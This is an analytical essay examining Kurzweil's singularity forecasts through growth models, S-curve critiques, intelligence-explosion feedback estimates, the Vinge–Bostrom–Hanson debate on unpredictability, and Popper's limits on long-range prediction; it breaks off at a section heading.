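Kurzweil's account of tools that make better tools is true in every row of the table. Even when p is 0.5, each advance speeds up the next in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate still falls toward zero. His argument needs feedback of a particular strength, and the account of tools doesn't establish how strong the feedback is. Doubling the level of technology multiplies the pace of discovery by 1.87 if p is 0.9 and by 2.14 if p is 1.1. Nobody can detect that difference by looking at how engineers work, but after a century it leads to levels of technology that differ by a factor of more than 800.

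Kurzweil knew about this border. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, he corrects the solution to his 2001 model and then tries stronger feedback. The model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, which he calls conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. He shows that if computing power instead rises exponentially with knowledge, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. The same happens in any version with p above 1. He rejects these results because he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" with finite matter and energy, and because his data look like a double exponential.

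The equation he prefers, with W for the world's knowledge, is

dW/dt = W + W × ln W.

He explains the extra term as a network effect. If each of n users gains a benefit proportional to log n, the whole network is worth n × log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, put the value at n², which Kurzweil thinks is too high. With Metcalfe's figure, the extra term would be W² and knowledge would become infinite on a definite date. So whether the model predicts very fast growth or a literal singularity depends on how much people benefit from a larger internet, which is a different matter from how fast they learn to build computers. Kurzweil appears to have chosen the term because it produces the curve he had already fitted. If so, his model restates the trend and gives no separate reason to expect it to continue.

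The historian Michael Bess also switches from exponential to hyperbolic growth, but by accident. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress in fourteen years and the same again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess keeps halving the interval and finds that after about 27 years, all the progress of the twentieth century fits into eight hours. He blames this absurd result on exponential growth, but intervals that halve every time imply hyperbolic growth. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumes, the intervals shrink much more slowly, and the fifteenth lasts eleven months rather than eight hours.

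### Modis and the ceiling

Modis thinks that the whole argument about feedback overlooks how growth ends. His chapter in the volume by Eden and colleagues starts from the logistic equation, which adds a ceiling K to exponential growth:

dA/dt = c × A × (1 − A/K).

When A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, growth slows to a stop. Modis calculates that when an S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is 15 percent above it, and he considers this the point where nobody can still confuse the two. The S-curve then still has a sevenfold rise left before it reaches its ceiling.

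Modis also argues that a process can't have much effect on society before it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling, much as a seedling below a tenth of its final height can still be eaten by rabbits. One of his examples is cumulative American oil production, which grew almost exponentially for a century and then slowed, following an S-curve. In the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all the horses used for personal transport, it was at 7 percent of its ceiling and had a fourteenfold rise left. He concludes that if the technologies in Kurzweil's charts already matter so much, they have at most about that much growth left.

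Kurzweil's answer is the succession of S-curves. Modis also describes long-term growth as a chain of S-curves, but he thinks the chain itself follows a larger S-curve, with product life cycles longest in the middle and shorter toward the end. On his account, a worker who loads boxes at a computer factory and notices that product names change three times as often as they used to could infer that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same observation as a sign of acceleration.

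Modis made enough forecasts to test his method. In 2012 he expected transistor counts to rise by a factor of eight at most. The newest Intel processor on his chart had about three billion transistors, which put the ceiling near 25 billion. By 2022 the best chips had 114 billion, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper. The chip with that count joins two pieces of silicon, but each is well above the ceiling. Doubling every two years would have given about 100 billion. Modis also thought that internet use had peaked at 72 percent of Americans and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union, but both figures have since passed 90 percent. He placed Windows XP, which then had the longest life cycle of any Windows version, at the middle of its S-curve, but Windows 10 later lasted longer.

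Modis set these ceilings too low partly because early data contain little information about them. An exponential exceeds its S-curve by the fraction E/K, where E is the exponential's current value and K is the ceiling. When the exponential is at 1 percent of the ceiling, the gap is 1 percent, smaller than the noise in most measurements. Modis therefore can't find a distant ceiling by fitting curves, and Kurzweil can't use a good exponential fit to rule one out.

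#### A trilemma about the word

This uncertainty is also part of a philosophical objection to the technological singularity, a trilemma about what "singularity" means. If the word has its literal mathematical sense, it refers to an infinity that appears in equations and probably never in nature. If it is a metaphor for the results of exponential growth, the data don't establish that growth is exponential, because they fit an S-curve equally well. If it has neither sense, it is meaningless, and so is any prediction that uses it.

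Kurzweil has always rejected the literal sense, so the metaphorical sense is the one that matters. The objection to it favors the S-curve because a natural law supposedly makes all growth logistic, in technology as in ecology. This is a stronger claim than that the data fit both curves.

The support for such a law is weak. The logistic equation describes a population in a habitat of fixed size, which is why its ceiling, K, is constant. New technologies keep enlarging their own habitat, as integrated circuits did when they made computers cheap enough for homes. Some natural growth also doesn't level off smoothly. Bess gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles until it runs out of fuel or blows the fuel apart. A law that predicts a ceiling but not its height is also hard to test. If its defenders blame every failed forecast on the fitting software or the choice of data, no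 evidence can count against it.

The claim that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever is much easier to defend, and Kurzweil accepts it. In 2001 he wrote that the limits of matter and energy would become an issue within a couple of centuries. The Argument from Acceleration requires exponential growth for only several decades, so a critic has to show that the ceiling on growth is close. If the ceiling is a thousand times the level that exponential growth would reach in 2045, growth along an S-curve would fall short of that level by only a tenth of a percent.

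The criticism that "Singularity" is meaningless is wrong once someone defines the term. For example, "The world economy will grow by more than 10 percent a year by 2045" is a clear prediction that could turn out to be false. The criticism does apply to anyone who changes the definition whenever a prediction fails.

### Nordmann on extrapolation

The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, denies that progress has accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have made far less difference. He attributes the steep rise in output since about 1750 to capitalism's new markets and finer division of labor,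 which he doesn't equate with technological progress.

His comparison measures how much an invention changes a life, which transistor counts leave out. But it depends on which inventions he picks, as Kurzweil's milestones do, and readers of the article replied with long lists of things he had omitted. A fall in child mortality also can't repeat indefinitely, because once nearly all children survive there is little left to gain.

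Nordmann also argues that even if progress had accelerated, the projection to the Singularity would still be a simple-minded extension of an existing pattern. He notes that Moore's law held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it, whereas enthusiasts apply the same curve to biology and the brain as if it would continue by itself. His example is devices that let people send signals from the brain to a computer. These sent 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that they would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the real limit was the great concentration each bit required.

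A twentyfold gain in four years is a doubling every eleven months, a rate that would have reached the speed of speech around 2013. In 2023 implants at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic by more than a decade. But researchers also got past the limit that Nordmann described, by decoding the movements of speech instead of making people select letters one by one. Kurzweil would call this a new paradigm that took over from an old one, but nobody could have worked out the new method from the curve.

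Kurzweil offers a mechanism as well as a trend line, but the mechanism is compatible with every value of p, so he still needs the line to predict how fast progress will go.

### Problems that get harder

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that an opposing force, which they called the complexity brake, counteracts the feedback. In their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), scientists find more variation in the brain the more closely they look, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more".

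AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen's argument against human-level AI by 2045. Such AI needs software as well as hardware. Engineers could get the software by understanding the brain scientifically, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these would succeed in time, because each depends on insights that arrive irregularly and show no sign of growing exponentially.

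In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complains that Allen appears not to have read his 2005 book, since the article cites only the 2001 essay. His main answer to the brake is that the brain's design has to fit into the genome. He estimates that the relevant part compresses to about 25 million bytes, less than many computer programs. He concludes that the brain must contain much repetition, so scientists don't have to work out every circuit separately.

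This limits how much there is to know about the brain's initial design, but it doesn't show how long the work will take, because a short description can be very hard to interpret. AI Impacts makes a similar complaint about Allen's argument, which is only qualitative. Even if progress is slow and the distance is long, we might still get there by 2045.

Both men expected AI to depend more on neuroscience than it has. Kurzweil thought the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain, and Allen doubted it could come in time by any route. The AI systems that now solve famous problems in mathematics are artificial networks trained on huge amounts of data, and their designers took only loose inspiration from biology. Allen may have been right that brain science was slowing down, but this mattered much less to AI than he thought.

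Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti turned the complexity brake into a formula in another chapter of the volume edited by Eden and colleagues. They treat intelligence as a set of separate abilities and let D be the sum of the gaps between a machine's performance and perfection on every ability that researchers know about. Research shrinks each gap exponentially, but every few years researchers in some fields discover a new ability, whose gap starts at full size. In their examples, D grows for a century, or stays near its starting value if later discoveries count for less.

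The formula is less discouraging than it looks, because D includes only known abilities. When scientists discover that vision has another component, D rises even though no machine has become worse. Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that an absolute measure would have to include undiscovered abilities from the start. Discovering an ability would then add nothing to the distance, and research would only reduce it. They also assume that each ability needs its own line of research, but a single training method has since improved vision, language and programming together.

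Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are near the surface and bite easily, while those that remain are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. He grants that artificial researchers could master large bodies of knowledge more easily than people do. But he thinks discoveries would still get harder to make, because the difficulty is a property of the problem, whoever works on it. Even slightly diminishing returns would add up to a large drag on growth over many rounds of self-improvement.

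AIs could keep designing smarter successors without causing an intelligence explosion, if minds get harder to design quickly enough as their intelligence rises. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, gives an example in which the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The example is inconsistent, because the same rule would have prevented the team from designing anything smarter than itself. In a consistent version, a designer of intelligence I produces a mind of intelligence 2 × √I. A team at level 1 builds an AI at level 2, which builds one at 2.8, the next is at 3.4, and so on toward a limit of 4.

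Naam and Thorstad show that AI could improve itself without runaway growth. Whether self-improvement would cause runaway growth depends on how strong the feedback is, and there is now some evidence about this.

### AI that does AI research

For most of history, people may have supplied the strong feedback themselves. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The blog calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with this kind of accelerating growth. The loop ended when richer families stopped having more children, which could explain why world population stopped growing hyperbolically and economic growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems can do research, output can again produce more researchers, because a company can spend its revenue on chips to run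 more copies.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether this would be enough. The paper distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or use robots to build more chips. Unlike the milestone charts, this is a causal argument, so whether it is right depends on the strength of the loops and not on whether progress has accelerated in the past.

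The test is how much output rises when research input doubles. If output more than doubles, AI researchers gain more from each round than they put into it, and the next round goes faster. This translates directly into the feedback equation. Let r be the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to A, then

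p = 2 − 1/r.

| r | p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (low estimate for software) | −0.5 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | 1 | the same |
| 1.2 (central estimate for software) | 1.17 | 11 percent shorter |
| 3.6 (high estimate for software) | 1.72 | 39 percent shorter |
| 5 (chips, counting all research inputs) | 1.8 | 43 percent shorter |

The estimates of r come from Forethought. For software, they range from a feedback loop that quickly fades to one that produces explosive growth. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50 percent. Adding chip design raises this to 75 percent, and adding chip production raises it to 90. Forethought calls the numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

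The figure for chips helps to settle the disagreement with Thorstad, who cites chips as a prime case of diminishing returns. Research effort had to double slightly more than four times to offset the 18-fold fall in research productivity between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty-one times, or five times for every doubling of effort. Ideas did get harder to find, as Thorstad says, but the returns were still far above the level at which automated research would accelerate. The growth rate stayed constant because the number of researchers grew much more slowly than the number of transistors.

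This doesn't prove that automation would have the same effect. The inputs included laboratories, materials and test factories as well as thinking, and Forethought expects lower returns when only the thinking increases. Returns may also fall as chips approach physical limits.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If machines speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. If they speed up only half, it becomes at most twice as fast. The formula for p applies only when almost no part of the process still has to wait for a person.

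Even full automation would not make progress instantaneous. Training a new leading model takes about three months, putting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Forethought estimates that the theoretical maximum is about a hundred times the recent pace, which would double the effective computing power used in training roughly every day. The loops would also reach limits, perhaps once software was about a trillion times more efficient and chips were a million times better.

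In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then improves more slowly until better chips and new factories allow progress to speed up again. On a chart, this would look much like the succession of S-curves that Kurzweil described in 2001, with a long flat stretch while the factories are being built.

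## Steepness, superhuman intelligence and unpredictability are three claims

If AI systems start to improve one another, they may produce the steep curve that Kurzweil expects. But machines could become more intelligent than people without progress becoming steep, and progress could become steep while people could still roughly predict its direction. People have used the word "singularity" for all three ideas since the 1990s, so they often take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

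### Bostrom's three meanings and Yudkowsky's three schools

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, because earlier conversations about it had wandered too much for anyone to test a single point. Thirteen commented, and Vinge answered them. The debate then continued for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

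The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in his comment that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, meant different things by "the singularity". He separated three:

- Verticality: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone creates artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence.
- Unpredictability: there comes a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

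Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether Vinge's definition of the singularity included all three. If machines become superhuman and progress becomes very fast, but people can still foresee a good deal, we could say either that no singularity has happened or that one has and Vinge described it wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people don't misunderstand one another.

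The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) later divided thinking about the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
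| Event Horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | That future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and superintelligence follows quickly | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that nobody can make such a prediction. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that the prediction underestimates progress, which will speed up once it runs at the pace of transistors instead of neurons. These two claims also conflict with each other, because saying that superhuman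 minds will rapidly improve themselves is a prediction about what they will do.

Yudkowsky's schools don't quite match Bostrom's meanings. Verticality is about how fast progress is, while the strong form of Accelerating Change is about how regular it is, and progress can be fast without being regular. Superintelligence is an event, whereas an intelligence explosion is one account of how machines reach superintelligence and what they do next.

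Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Anders Sandberg, who also took part in the 1998 debate, later surveyed mathematical models of a singularity. He concluded that data on past growth can test only models in which the singularity comes from a large process already under way. Such data probably can't support or undermine a model of an intelligence explosion, or of a prediction horizon beyond which forecasts are no better than a naive guess. So even if Kurzweil's charts were flawless, they would support only the claim about accelerating change.

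### Each claim without the others

Kurzweil's own forecast describes growth that is very fast and easy to extrapolate. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he uses his formula for twentieth-century computers to date several milestones. By that formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. By 2059, one cent buys that much. The formula may be wrong, but its steepness does not make the dates hard to calculate.

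A steeper curve makes predicted dates more exact, so errors in estimating the brain's capacity barely move Kurzweil's hardware dates. By his formula, a tenfold error would move a date by almost fourteen years around 1900, four years around 2000 and just over two years around 2049. But a steeper curve also makes it harder to predict the level for a given year. A one-year timing error changes the predicted level by less than 20 percent in 1900 and by a factor of almost three in 2049.

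Bostrom gave another example of fast progress without superhuman minds. If engineers learned to build things atom by atom, but nobody had created a superintelligence, he expected progress to be very fast by the standards of the time. He didn't think it would amount to a singularity, because people would still have to design all the complicated machines and medical instruments. Vinge agreed, and thought progress would eventually level off as the design problems became too complex.

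Progress can also be slow and still take a turn that nobody foresees. In 1998 Sandberg asked what would happen if nanoscale computer parts, which seemed likely by about 2020 under Moore's law, arrived ten years late. Rather than wait, the industry might write more efficient software or use many processors in parallel, and by 2030 it might have gone in another direction. Something similar happened when single processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s. Chipmakers turned to parallel designs, and graphics chips built for video games became the hardware that most AI runs on. The email-list post *Re: The Singularity* pointed out that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898 either, even though they faced neither superhuman machines nor a vertical curve of progress.

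#### More's "Surge"

The philosopher Max More described the remaining case, superhuman machines in a world that changes gradually. He had no doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow almost automatically. He noted that people already have human-level intelligence and haven't found a way to make themselves much smarter. He thought the step to superintelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

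More's other argument is the important one here, because it applies even if superintelligence arrives suddenly. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of other people, companies and machines. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. Most of the time it would have to work at the pace of slower organizations, so one superintelligence, or a few, would hardly speed up the economy. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he concluded.

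Mathematics sped up suddenly in 2026 while most of the economy still runs on older habits and institutions, which fits part of this picture. But the AI systems behind the speedup are very new, and More also expected superintelligence to have a large effect if it became widespread. He mainly ruled out change within hours or weeks, not rapid change in general.

In his 2002 conversation with Kurzweil, More still expected a surge that was fast by historical standards but nowhere near vertical. Within the previous four years he had described this surge as the alternative to a Singularity, but now "Singularity as Surge" was one of three definitions of the Singularity, and the one he expected to come true. He added that life after the surge would probably be largely incomprehensible to people as they are today.

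### Why Vinge thought the future was unknowable

Vinge came to his view as a novelist. In his 1993 paper, he wrote that science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their unimaginable civilizations millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now became unknowable within decades because it produced characters more intelligent than their author.

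The underlying argument is that to know what a mind will think of, you have to be able to think of it yourself. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue. Once minds better than ours make the important decisions, the argument goes, we can't foresee what they will decide, and so we can't foresee history. Vinge compared people's understanding of such minds to a goldfish's understanding of people.

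None of this depends on how fast the minds work. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after living the equivalent of a thousand years. He called a human-level mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind.

A sped-up human mind would be hard to keep up with for a different reason. At a million times normal speed, it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. A person who read a full record of those thoughts could understand every step, but might need a year to finish reading. By then the fast mind would have done another million years of thinking. This is close to Kurzweil's test for the Singularity, which is technical progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow. More time might not help a person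 understand a mind that was better in kind rather than just faster.

Faster progress can also reduce how far ahead people can see. Suppose they can see roughly two doublings ahead. If technology doubles every ten years, they can see twenty years ahead, and if it doubles every five, they can see ten. In the 2002 dialogue, More describes such a moving horizon and notes that it isn't tied to a particular date. When the doubling time is constant, the horizon stays the same distance away, so nobody reaches it. The transhumanist writer Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on who is looking. He thought that most people in 1998 had already passed theirs.

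#### Speed as a side effect

Vinge did expect rapid change, but in his reply to Bostrom he called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He argued by analogy with earlier history. Natural selection tries out solutions only by letting animals live or die. People can try them out in their heads, thousands of times faster, and machines that run such simulations faster still might bring another leap of the same kind.

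Hanson didn't think that speed followed so easily. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer who works on making himself 1 percent smarter, and they assume that this task stays equally hard as he improves. If the first step takes a year, the next takes slightly less, and infinitely many steps take

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 years.

The engineer would become infinitely intelligent in just over a century. But if each step is 1 percent harder than the one before, every step takes a year, and his intelligence grows by a steady 1 percent annually. Like Thorstad, Hanson expected the task to get harder as the easiest improvements ran out. He observed that computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law. He also argued that a one-time gain in thinking speed would raise output without making it grow faster afterward.

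Hanson's objection leaves the goldfish argument untouched. If he is right about growth, superhuman minds could still arrive, improve slowly, and baffle everyone.

### Objections to the wall

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had made Unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity, because doing so created "a mental block". He pointed out that the claim is strong, since it means that nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence, not just that people know little about it now. If that were true, trying to make the outcome good would be pointless, because nobody could tell which actions would help.

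Bostrom himself replied that one can sometimes predict a mind's goals without predicting its methods. A superintelligence would have great power to arrange the world as it wanted, so someone who knew its values would know roughly where the world was heading. Its makers would choose those values, unless they made a serious mistake. Bostrom therefore suggested listing the values that influential people would probably hold when the first superintelligence appeared. Each value defines a "track" that ends in a world containing as much of that value as possible. He was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread into space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

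Deep Blue shows why this works. A spectator in 1997 who couldn't guess the computer's next move could still predict that it would beat almost any human player, because its goal was known and it was good at reaching it. But this predicts only the final outcome. In history, people also have to live through the steps that lead to the outcome, and those remain hard to predict. Bostrom's method also depends on knowing which people will build the first superintelligence, what they will want by then, and whether they will succeed in giving it those values. These are questions about human politics and engineering, so a prediction could fail for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of understanding a superhuman mind.

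Bostrom conceded that even someone who knew the goal might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would best achieve it, or to imagine what living in such a world would feel like. In that sense people might be like goldfish. But he denied that this would stop them from making useful predictions.

Hanson attacked the goldfish comparison, which assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that each is incomprehensible to those below it. He argued that goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish can't think abstractly at all. People can, and they have general language and sciences of computation and mind, so they should be able to understand a good deal about much more capable minds. He added that groups already understand and run systems too complex for any single member. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather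 than end at a sharp horizon.

Hanson's argument is a good reply to the claim that superhuman minds are incomprehensible in principle, but it helps less with forecasting. A person may be able to follow a mathematical proof once an expert explains it, yet still have been unable to predict it. Similarly, Hanson's argument shows that people could learn about superhuman minds once those minds exist, but Vinge's wall is about predicting them before they exist.

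The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" means. He noted that few predictions are certain, and that predicting something only means giving possible futures unequal probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone could see that he very likely would. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that people could make no useful predictions of this sort about a world run by AI.

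By his standard, the claim that one can predict nothing is almost certainly false, but the standard is very easy to meet. Someone who gives one outcome a probability of 28 percent and three others 24 percent each has made a prediction, though it is barely useful. Equal probabilities also depend on how a person lists the possibilities. Someone who lists only "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out" gives survival 50 percent, but splitting survival into nine versions and weighting all ten outcomes equally raises it to 90 percent.

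Nielsen's best examples of useful predictions are limits. No machine, however intelligent, is likely to send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Even old theories can therefore yield new knowledge of what future technology can't do. Computer scientists have identified problems that no conventional computer can solve efficiently, however clever its program. But Bostrom's definition already makes an exception for what follows from physics, so these limits do little to refute it. Nielsen was unsure how much people could say about social, political and economic institutions, which most people would care about more.

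### Vinge's milder claim

Vinge found that critics objected most often to the idea that superhumans would be unknowable. He had expected them to doubt that machines could equal people. He admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and restated his position that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of continued technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

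He wrote that his intuition still favored the stronger view, but that over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed picture had come to seem more plausible to him. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's, and would depend on a vast unconscious system that gave it extraordinarily good intuition. Such a creature would be fairly easy to imagine, since people also depend on a lot of unconscious thinking.

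In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) wrote in a closing message to the email list that his two points left the form of the posthuman world completely open. He then ranked several possible outcomes. He put a very hard takeoff, meaning an extremely rapid transition, first. He put no singularity at all second, which could happen if people never learned to manage the complexity of large software. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) used "hard takeoff" for a transition that might take less than 100 hours and "soft takeoff" for one that takes years. He again described what lies beyond the singularity as less knowable and predictable than what came before, and stressed that a singularity need not involve anything infinite.

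The milder claim, that the future only becomes less understandable, is much easier to defend, but it no longer describes a wall. People can still ask how much less understandable the future becomes, in which respects, and how far ahead. The claim also implies nothing about when superhuman minds will arrive or how quickly they will change the world. Someone could reject Vinge's dramatic opinions about both and still accept his two points.

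### Where Kurzweil stands

Kurzweil accepts that machines will surpass human intelligence and that progress will become extremely fast. His position on unpredictability is less clear, because he borrows the image of an event horizon but also describes life after the Singularity in detail.

In 2002 Kurzweil told More that a "wall" implied infinite change, and he illustrated the wall with the event horizon of a black hole. His own analysis led to a surge in which growth stayed finite. Yet four years later, in his reply to Kelly, he used the event horizon to illustrate his own view.

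Kurzweil argues against the wall by showing that his curve is finite at every date, but Vinge never said that anything would become infinite. Vinge's reason for believing in a wall was that people can't think the thoughts of minds better than theirs, and this would be just as true if progress were slow.

He has a better answer in the same conversation. He argues that people will enhance their own minds, so changes that nobody could follow today may be comprehensible by the time they happen. At any moment, someone will understand what is happening, though it may be a superintelligence. This answers the fear of being left behind, at least for people who choose enhancement. But it doesn't make the changes predictable in advance, because an enhanced mind in 2045 can't help an unenhanced author write a forecast in 2005. And if only a superintelligence understands the changes, everyone else will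 be unable to follow them, as Vinge said.

Kurzweil could use Bostrom's distinction to make his position consistent. He could say that people can predict many facts about the world after the Singularity but can't imagine what it will be like to live in it. That would fit his 2024 remark that we can't comprehend such a radical shift, and he could still make forecasts.

Kurzweil would still face the conflict that Yudkowsky identified. In the dialogue with More, he expects machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence before 2030. Yet the formula behind his dates of 2049 and 2059 comes from the twentieth century, when people designed the computers, and its curve continues smoothly past 2030 as if it made no difference who the designers were. Kurzweil could answer that machines will take over just as people become too slow, which would keep progress on the same curve. But the machines would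 then have to contribute about as much as the formula requires. If they doubled the pace from 2030 onward, the milestone he dates to 2049 would arrive around 2040. If they made progress ten times as fast, it would arrive around 2032.

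## Why long-term prediction is hard at any speed of progress

Kurzweil chose the date of 2045 some forty years in advance, and forecasts over that distance often go wrong, whatever their subject. Forecasts got worse with distance long before anyone built a computer, and they would still do so if technology stopped improving tomorrow. Someone who hears that nobody can see past the Singularity may mistake this general difficulty for Kurzweil's claim that progress will become very steep.

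The claim that the far future is hard to predict can be stated precisely. For a large set of similar questions, let e(h) be the average error of the best forecasts that anyone can make h years ahead. This error rises with h until it reaches the error of a naive guess, such as assuming that nothing will change. The distance at which this happens is the prediction horizon. Error rises this way for every forecaster in every century, though much faster for some kinds of question than for others.

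Predictions get harder on average as they reach further ahead, but there are exceptions. A commenter in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a 2019 online discussion, gives two extremes: the Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, and nobody has any idea how a coin will land in ten years. A coin flip tomorrow is just as hard to predict. A few questions even get easier with distance. For example, it is safer to predict that a ninety-year-old will die within forty years than within four.

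### Popper on future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper thought he had a logical proof that nobody can predict the course of history, at least so far as it depends on discoveries. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can use scientific methods to predict what people will discover later.

Popper's argument depends mainly on its second premise, that people cannot predict how scientific knowledge will grow. If people knew today what they will discover tomorrow, they would already have discovered it. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood the internet and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

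Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper has only defined his terms. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that we don't have yet, then we lack it by definition, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The exam may contain only questions the students can answer. The article still considers many surprises likely in the next hundred years, because there were so many in the past. This replaces Popper's proof with a generalization from experience, which is enough to support the claim that the far future is hard to predict.

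Popper's argument also explains why predicting further ahead is harder. A fifty-year forecast has to account for fifty years of discoveries instead of one, and the later discoveries build on earlier ones that nobody has made yet.

The blog post raises the question of what Kurzweil would think of Popper's second premise. He could answer that he predicts how much computing people will be able to buy, not the inventions themselves. The Mises Wire article mentions a similar case, in which people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. His answer would work well for the price of computing but less well for the Singularity, because how deeply a technology changes human life depends on what people invent.

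Another of Popper's objections applies more directly to Kurzweil's method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions. Society isn't isolated and doesn't repeat itself in this way. People who prophesy about it usually rely on trends, and a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. Popper gave technical progress, which Kurzweil says follows a "law of accelerating returns", as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law.

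### Small causes with large effects

Some systems amplify small differences. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every d days. If the first measurements are off by a small amount ε, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, then it stays useful for

d × log₂(Δ/ε) days.

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast fails when the error is 64 times its original size, the forecast lasts 12 days. Instruments ten times as accurate extend it to about 19 days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate extend it to about 32. Each extra week requires instruments about 11 times as accurate.

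Small, unpredictable events can also change history. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the American presidency. A rainstorm in the right county might have changed the result, and nobody in 1990 could have forecast whether it would rain there on election day.

Some things can still be predicted far ahead. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Chicago on a given day in July 2045, but they can say that July will be warmer than the January before it. Some social processes also correct themselves, as when a shortage raises prices and the higher prices bring in new suppliers. Kurzweil has compared technology to a gas, in which the path of each molecule is unpredictable but the pressure and temperature of the whole follow simple laws. One can test whether technology behaves this way by checking how well old forecasts did.

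### The record of long-range forecasts

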